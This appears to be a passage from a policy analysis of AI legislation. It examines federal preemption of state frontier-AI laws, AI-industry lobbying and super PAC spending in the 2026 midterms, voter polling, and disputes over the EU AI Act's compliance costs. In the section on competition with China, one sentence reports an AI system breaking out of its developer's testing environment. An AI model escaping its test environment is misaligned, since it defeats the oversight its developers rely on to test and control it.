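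The argument about competition with China is shorter and usually comes without evidence. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. To support this, advocates would have to show that state rules delay American models, and by how much. The best available evidence is indirect. DeepSeek's progress with limited computing power suggests that a delay of a few months could matter.

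But the argument that regulation helps China catch up applies to strict rules whether Congress or the states make them, so it isn't specifically an argument for preemption. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than any of the three state laws. It requires continuous outside assessment of the largest developers, and it lets the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If regulation helps China catch up, this bill would help it more than SB 53 does. Houchin co-sponsored the bill anyway, and argued for it by pointing out that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

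Opponents can also say that other federal decisions matter more to the race with China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

### The case for leaving it to the states

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York and Illinois built on SB 53 and that the June draft included many of the same provisions, which is some evidence of such copying.

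The experiments have hardly begun, because the first official summaries and audits under the three laws are still to come. Congress has so far copied the wording of state laws without knowing how well they work. The similarity of the three laws, which weakens the patchwork argument, also weakens this one, because nearly identical laws don't test very different approaches.

Child protection was among the most effective arguments against the moratorium, which would also have blocked state laws on chatbots. The argument's strength depends on the wording of each bill. The FRONTIER Act explicitly preserves laws that protect minors from harm by AI, so an advocate would be wrong to say that it would undo them.

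The remaining worry is how companies would use a preemption clause in court. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in the June draft to strike down state measures. Their prediction was reasonable, since many laws regulate both a product and the model behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Utah's HB 286 would probably lose its general safety plan but keep its child protection plan, and a court might have to decide which plan an incident report belonged to.

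Carson argued that states had protected families "even as Congress has stalled on creating guardrails". The record up to late 2026 supports his claim about Congress, which had passed no frontier AI law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the June package bills that had cleared a committee had reached the House floor. At the debate in December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

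This is a strong objection to the moratorium and the executive order, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. It is weaker against a bill that contains federal rules, because passing the bill would end the inaction. Fiefia himself said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to how the FRONTIER Act divides responsibility.

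*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey doesn't settle who should regulate, because someone who holds that view could favour a federal law that overrides state laws or one that doesn't.

Both sides point to how quickly AI is changing. Opponents of preemption say states must be free to respond to new dangers, and SB 53 became law less than nine months after it was introduced. Supporters say a federal agency can update its rules faster than fifty legislatures can amend their laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders.

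The bill's thresholds are a weak point in the supporters' argument. The sponsors' summary mentions the under secretary's power to raise them but no power to lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the agency might have to wait for Congress to act, and Section 9 would stop states from adopting their own reporting rules in the meantime.

### Floor preemption and the new majorities

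On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that switches to floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

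A federal floor, which states could exceed, would address Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling but give the industry much less. Schruers said the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Under a floor, Illinois or any other state could still require more than Congress does. Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and developers would get uniform rules, though at the strictest level.

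Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but count only incidents in which someone died, while the federal rule allows 15 days and includes near misses. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a weaker definition. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The revised text could settle this, but Trahan has not yet published it, so both sides are arguing about a summary.

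The midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, which makes a federal ceiling much less likely. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and is drafting his own bill with a floor. But he doesn't oppose preemption in principle, and said in 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

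Passing a federal floor will still be hard. The Democrats have 56 senators, four fewer than they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Companies that already comply with three state laws may prefer no federal law to one that keeps those laws in force and adds to them. Republicans who agreed to federal audits in return for a single national rule would have less reason to vote for the audits alone.

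The elections also change how convincing some of the arguments are. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, so more states will probably pass AI laws. That could make the patchwork argument more accurate just as Congress becomes less receptive to it. Democrats will find it harder to complain about federal inaction when they control both chambers, although they can blame Trump if he vetoes a bill.

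## What do lobbying and campaign records show?

The November 2026 elections were the first in which AI money played a large part. Some of that money is public because companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, and political committees must report what they spend on candidates. Advocates often cite these reports as proof that the other side is buying favorable laws. The reports are good evidence of who spent how much, but they can't establish that the money changed anyone's vote.

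### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own federal lobbyists files a report every quarter. The report gives one total for lobbying spending, names the lobbyists, and lists the matters they worked on (often by bill number) and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file separate reports on what each client paid them. The client's own total normally includes those payments, so adding the two together counts them twice.

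Suppose a developer reports $1.5 million in lobbying spending for a quarter and lists the FRONTIER Act among twenty matters and the House among its contacts. The company doesn't have to disclose how much it spent on that bill, whether it wanted the bill passed, defeated or amended, which members its lobbyists met, or what studies they presented. A developer that wanted stricter audits and a trade association that wanted broader preemption could therefore file nearly identical reports.

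Lobbying totals from different companies aren't strictly comparable because a company may use either the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public, or the narrower definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Neither definition usually covers grants to think tanks.

In California, organisations that employ lobbyists report quarterly and list the bills they lobbied on, but they don't divide their spending by bill, so a company's report doesn't show what it spent on SB 53. New York's reports have the same gap for the RAISE Act. California's committee analyses partly make up for this by listing supporters and opponents. Colorado's rules are more useful because lobbyists must state whether a client supports a bill, opposes it, wants it amended or is only monitoring it.

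### $7.5 million in a quarter

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

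The growth in spending doesn't show that opposition to frontier AI bills grew. Anthropic wanted compulsory testing of frontier models, and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules during that same quarter. Nvidia had a separate interest in selling chips to China, and its chief executive had lobbied the administration about this for months in 2025, as Lau and colleagues describe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", which is wrong even for these three companies.

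Some of the growth may reflect the amount of AI legislation there was to lobby on. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. The $7.5 million figure leaves out Google, Meta and the trade associations, so it understates the industry's total. But adding Google's and Meta's spending would include lobbying on other subjects, such as antitrust and privacy, because their reports don't separate out the cost of lobbying on AI.

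### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs disclose more than lobbyists do. They must name their donors and report which candidate each ad purchase supports or opposes. They don't have to explain why they support or oppose a candidate, and nonprofits that work alongside them can often keep their donors secret.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. It has one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a nonprofit for issue advertising. It follows the plan of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which draws on an investigation by *The Intercept*, describes the plan as building a large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and giving to allies in both parties.

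Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the rival network, Public First, to back candidates who want more oversight of AI. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic had given half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the network, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In June the Los Angeles Times reported that millions more had come from undisclosed donors. Concerns about secret industry money in politics therefore apply to both networks.

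| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million by mid-2026 |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, won in November | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

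The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a wire story from the week of the election. Public First's spending figure and Leading the Future's $125 million come from the groups themselves. According to HR NEWS, Leading the Future's main committee had reported raising only $50.3 million directly, so the rest may have been pledges or gifts to other parts of the network.

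If these figures are right, the network that wanted stricter rules spent more than the one that wanted lighter ones. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds both sides together and counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. People can reasonably object to companies helping to choose their own regulators, whatever rules the companies want. But the combined figure doesn't show that the two networks were often spending to promote opposite policies.

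### Why the advertisements left out AI

Leading the Future's first ads, in December 2025, included one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. It called him a "Trump conservative" and referred to American investment in technology and the race to beat China, but never mentioned AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Most later ads from both networks didn't mention AI directly either. The Los Angeles Times quotes an ad for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah that repeated Trump's promise that she "will never let you down", and one that praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to drug companies.

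A super PAC talks about whatever will persuade voters in the district to choose its candidate. Trump's approval matters a great deal in a Republican primary in Utah, whereas few people anywhere choose a candidate because of AI. Leading the Future had another reason to avoid the subject, because the public was turning against the industry. Unpopularity can't explain why Public First avoided it too, since its network supported Maloy for her work on AI regulation, which most voters would probably have liked, and the ad still relied on Trump.

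A voter who heard that Hoyle stood up to drug companies was not voting on safety audits, so neither the winner of such a race nor the group that paid for the ads can claim that constituents endorsed a position on AI. But the winner and other politicians know who paid. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, lawmakers were the intended audience for the spending, and it didn't matter that the ads were about other issues.

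### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks rarely opposed each other in the same race. The exception was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, as its first target. Bores was not close to leading the race then. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had "missed", because being the industry's first enemy boosted Bores's campaign. By June, Bores and another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, led the field in polls.

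The ads against Bores contained little criticism of the RAISE Act. They attacked him for the support he had received from technology billionaires, although the network running the ads also gets its money from technology investors. Their main target was his support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. One ad used the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", which treated AI safety as a good thing and Bores as the wrong person to provide it. Public First's side told the opposite story, with Bores as the hero, a computer engineer who saw the danger of unregulated AI and wrote a law to hold Big Tech accountable.

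Bores lost on 23 June and blamed AI "oligarchs", but his outside supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Another super PAC, whose largest backers included an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, had spent at least $1.7 million supporting him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, nevertheless portrays him as a politician defeated by Big Tech's money.

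A single race can't show whether $8 million of attacks hurt Bores more than $15 million of praise helped him, whether he would have lost anyway, or whether he would have finished further back if the industry had ignored him.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores succeeded but lost it donor support. OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

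State legislators considering sponsoring a frontier AI bill may still remember what happened to Bores. They can also look at Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Both won House seats in November with Public First's help.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85 percent, while Public First's won 10 of 17, or 59 percent. These rates depend mostly on which races each network entered. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have a 40 percent chance, should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, so it could have achieved a similar record without influencing the results.

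A super PAC's record also depends on which stage of the election is counted. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that by April Leading the Future was claiming a string of primary victories, including that of Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina. Buckhout lost in November, as did Aaron Flint in Montana, who had won his primary by 30 points with the help of $877,000 in ads. Al Olszewski, who lost that primary to Flint, told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't compete with that kind of money. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, and it is hard to attribute a 30-point margin to ads alone.

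Critics of the industry prefer to count only competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is a better measure than the overall win rate, but it reflects cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending. The crypto group Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, while shortly before the election only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

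A loss doesn't prove that the money was useless. In South Carolina, American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Republicans lost across the country that night, including nearly all the statewide races in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $224 million on them. Graham might have lost by more without the ads.

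Election results also don't show what winners will do in office. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. His election counts as a win for the network, even though its spending didn't gain his support on this issue. Spending can also influence legislators who never received any of it. A legislator may drop a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, and no campaign record would show it.

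### One percent or 56 percent?

After the election, both sides cited polls about what voters had meant. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Lau and colleagues cite this poll when they write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

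Both results can be right, because the pollsters asked different questions. Buchanan's figure counts voters who ranked AI as their top issue, while the exit poll asked how much a single issue mattered, so voters could call many issues major. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll with a result close to Buchanan's, in which 3 percent of voters chose AI data centers as the country's most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. American television networks have long shared an exit poll, so the CBS finding may not independently confirm NBC's result.

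A bigger problem for the mandate claim is that people can oppose data centers for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Opposing a data center because of electricity bills doesn't imply support for incident reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some opponents may never have heard of it.

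The same survey found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that the issue won votes for Democrats, because some people may have turned against data centers after turning against Trump, who had promoted them loudly. Reason also mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads did worse than Democrats who didn't. But candidates in difficult districts may have been more likely to run those ads, which could partly explain the difference.

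Votes on local ballot measures are stronger evidence, because people were deciding directly about data centers. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 such contests, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Voters have given local officials a clear instruction about land use.

At most, politicians can read the polls as permission to legislate on frontier AI. Two thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and Buchanan's respondents put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Like the earlier issue polls, these results don't show which law voters want.

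### Does money change votes?

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on election spending, writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". Political scientists have found much weaker effects on votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donor's interests. Positive results are also hard to interpret, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. The review predates super PACs and covers contributions that are limited by law, so an $8 million attack campaign may work differently from a $5,000 contribution.

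There is better evidence that money buys access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The researchers randomised whether each request revealed that the attendees were donors. When it did, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. Camp and colleagues' experiments with lobbyists suggest that access doesn't guarantee agreement. But a developer that meets officials while a bill is still in draft can get a definition or deadline changed without persuading anyone to switch their vote.

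Campaign money can also change who gets elected. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on which candidate voters chose in general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought it could build up little-known candidates and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Most of the 49 experiments tested methods such as mail, phone calls and visits rather than heavy television advertising, so they don't show what $8 million of advertising did in Manhattan.

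Lobbying money is probably most useful for blocking legislation. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because existing policy is so hard to change. A federal bill has to get through committee, both chambers and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, similarly said after the election that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

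Delay in Congress leaves SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force, which Leading the Future wanted to avoid. The group also needs the support of 60 senators to replace those laws with a single national rule.

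## Are the same arguments used over the EU AI Act?

Many of the companies that lobby in Washington and Sacramento also lobby in Brussels over the EU AI Act, which has a wider scope. The Act mainly regulates uses of AI, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students. Negotiators added rules for developers of general-purpose models late in the process, and only those rules resemble a frontier AI bill. Opponents used much the same arguments against both parts of the Act.

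### Where advocates can influence an EU law

The European Commission drafts EU laws and publishes an impact assessment with its major proposals. For the AI Act it also consulted the public. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, reviewed 408 position papers from that consultation. Up to 84 percent of the papers raised no explicit concern about costs. Many more papers discussed the definition of "high-risk" than raised such concerns, and at least 18 percent called the definition unclear or in need of improvement.

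The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a review panel, checks the impact assessment before the Commission can go ahead. In December 2020 it rejected the first draft, partly because the costs for regulated systems were unclear. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) approved a second draft in March but still found that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost figures or given their sources. The draft listed the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable". EU legislators therefore had an official estimate of companies' costs, which California's appropriations committees don't provide, but no figure for the main benefit to compare it with.

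After the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each prepared amendments. Parliament's committees mostly meet in public, while the Council does much of its work in closed working parties. Denmark's comments on the first 29 articles, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), carry a notice restricting them to a "specific community of recipients". Small teams from the three institutions then negotiated the final text in private, so an advocate without contacts among them could easily learn about a compromise too late to object.

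Lobbying continues after the Act is adopted, because officials and experts still have to write guidelines, technical standards and a code of practice. The Commission can also propose revising the Act, which gives advocates who lost the first time another chance.

### How €1 billion became €31 billion

Renda and colleagues imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting five requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, would cost €29,277 a year in staff time and purchases, or about 17 percent of the development cost. To get totals for the EU, they applied this rate to forecasts of AI spending. They then assumed only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk and deducted the cost of work companies would have done anyway.

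The Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a much larger figure in July 2021, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Benjamin Mueller, the center's analyst who wrote it, also claimed that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The table adds up the study's yearly figures for the EU from 2021 to 2025.

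| Assumptions | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| All AI systems covered, higher market forecast | €31.3 billion |
| Same, but only 10 percent of systems covered | €3.1 billion |
| Same, minus what companies already do | €2.4 billion |
| Same, with the lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

The first row almost exactly matches Mueller's total. Coverage explains most of the gap. Assuming 10 percent coverage instead of 100 percent removes €28 billion, and deducting existing practice removes less than €1 billion more. CCIA made a similar mistake in its $600 billion estimate for preemption when it credited a change in the law with all of AI's contribution to growth.

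CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the researchers behind the study, said that Mueller had "grossly" exaggerated the cost, but accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 percent figure. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's choice of 10 percent was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35 percent of the economy were exposed. However, the act covers particular uses within a sector, such as grading students, and most school software isn't used for that. Even if 35 percent of systems were high-risk, the total cost would be about €8.5 billion after deducting the cost of existing practices. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller himself said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", which is correct and a good reason not to publish a total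 that assumes all of them will be.

More persuasively, he asked why companies need a law if they already make their systems accurate and robust. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. Both points are fair and apply equally to the RAISE Act, whose sponsors also cited existing precautions.

The fall in investment looks like double counting. Tech Monitor puts it at €10.9 billion, the same amount Mueller's press release gives for yearly compliance costs in 2025. Mueller seems to have assumed that every euro spent on compliance reduces AI investment by a euro, without separate evidence of how investors would react.

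The study's total could still be too low, because Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and consultants. They also described the true share of high-risk systems as "unknown". Five years later, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* tried to measure that share by having a language model and legal reviewers classify German AI start-ups. Of the 559 start-ups it could classify, 25.4 percent had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent "does not apply to German AI startups".

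But the Commission had estimated the share of AI applications, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest application. The 628 start-ups in its full sample had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use, those would make up about 6 percent of the total, well within the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since some companies will have had several and the institute could not classify 69 other companies. The Commission's draft guidelines could raise it further. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes a broad reading that would capture more AI in regulated products than businesses may have expected.

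### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. That November, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They argued that the risks come from how people use AI rather than from the technology itself, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

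Two start-ups featured heavily in this argument, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Their supporters presented them as Europe's chance to compete with American developers and said strict rules could ruin them. One of Mistral's best-known advocates was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become one of its advisers and shareholders.

Civil society groups and scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, replied that exempting the models would shift responsibility to the many smaller companies that build on them. Those companies can't inspect a model's training or repair a flaw in it. Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting small European businesses. The three governments were right that a hiring tool's risks depend largely on its use, but that doesn't help a company that has bought a defective model. The Future Society published its estimate of developers' compliance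 costs in December, as the negotiations were ending.

Negotiators agreed on binding rules that month. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

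The predictions about the two start-ups have not held up well. Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models in 2024, before the rules applied, so complying with them can't have been the cause. The rules did not ruin Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after they took effect. It might have raised more without them.

Some critics of Mistral also overstated their case. When Microsoft announced an investment in the company in February 2024, they took it as proof that the European champion had been a front for Big Tech. The investment was only about €15 million and gave Microsoft little ownership, though it was a reason to ask what Mistral had told governments about its talks with Microsoft.

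### The code of practice and the campaign for delay

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

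A company could sign the code and still object to the act's timetable. A week before the code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause the act's main duties for two years. CCIA's European branch had also called for a pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The letter may have contributed to that proposal, although Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised simpler rules well before it was sent (Meyers, 2024, *Implementing the AI Act*).

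The best reason to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties was that the technical standards weren't ready. *Making digital regulation work*, on the OECD's AI policy site, projected that most of them would be ready only in late 2025 or early 2026, while most of the duties were due in August 2026. Implementing a single standard can take 6 to 12 months, and the standards bodies were planning about 35. But companies help write these standards, and they have less reason to finish them on time if the duties are postponed whenever the standards are late.

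The campaign also revived the figures from 2021. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), which argues the case of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, puts the cost of complying with the act at €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues had the same figure as their upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, with €726 million for the EU. If Bonefeld-Dahl took her figure from that study, it is more than four times too high for the EU. She does not explain the €31 billion in the headline, either in the text or in the notes.

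She also cites the study for the claim that a company with 50 workers would face an initial cost of at least €320,000. The appliedAI Institute quotes the study as giving a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for such a company, so she appears to have used the top of the range as her minimum.

Her example of a manufacturer is more useful. The company had developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, but dropped the project after reviewing the act's requirements. One case can't show how common this is, but compliance estimates leave out losses like this one.

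The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force. The delay therefore helped banks, employers and manufacturers more than it helped OpenAI or Anthropic as model developers.

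### What EU lobbying records show

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their yearly spending in a public transparency register, usually as a range. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up the digital industry's declarations in 2025 and got €151 million a year. The figures are self-reported and cover every digital issue, not only AI.

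Senior Commission officials and members of Parliament also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The lists show who got access to senior officials, but they describe the subject of each meeting only briefly and, like US lobbying reports, don't show what each side asked for.

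EU records are least helpful on the 2023 fight, because much of the pressure was on ministers in Paris, Berlin and Rome, whose meetings don't appear in them. Document requests can reveal more. In June 2023 *Time* magazine used them to obtain a paper OpenAI had sent EU officials the year before, which said that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. By the time the paper became public, Sam Altman was asking the US Senate for safety requirements. The two statements concerned different rules, but a legislator who knew of both could have asked Altman which requirements he would accept.

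### What carries over to the United States, and what doesn't

Opponents in both Europe and the United States say that rules will hurt start-ups, that the harms are unproven and that legislators should wait. Bonefeld-Dahl's claim that there is "no evidence of harm" in the sectors she represents resembles the case against SB 1047. Supporters also attack opponents' motives in similar ways. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to check the biographies of a think tank's board members before trusting its reports. That is sensible, but readers can only tell whether the €31 billion figure is wrong by examining the calculation.

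Opponents of the AI Act can't use the patchwork argument in its American form, because the act gives 27 countries one set of rules. They complain about overlapping EU laws instead, and Bonefeld-Dahl counts nearly 40 new technology regulations in six years. American companies that ask Congress for a single standard will therefore probably keep lobbying over its content if they get one. In Europe, the rival in arguments about competition is often the American developers themselves, rather than China as in Washington.

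The EU also offers a partial test of the argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than models, which CalChamber made against SB 1047 and France, Germany and Italy made in 2023. The AI Act did regulate uses, and when those duties were about to apply, trade associations asked for a delay and a narrower scope. These associations were not all among those who had argued for regulating uses, and the missing standards were a real problem. Still, legislators who replace rules for models with rules for uses may still face opposition.
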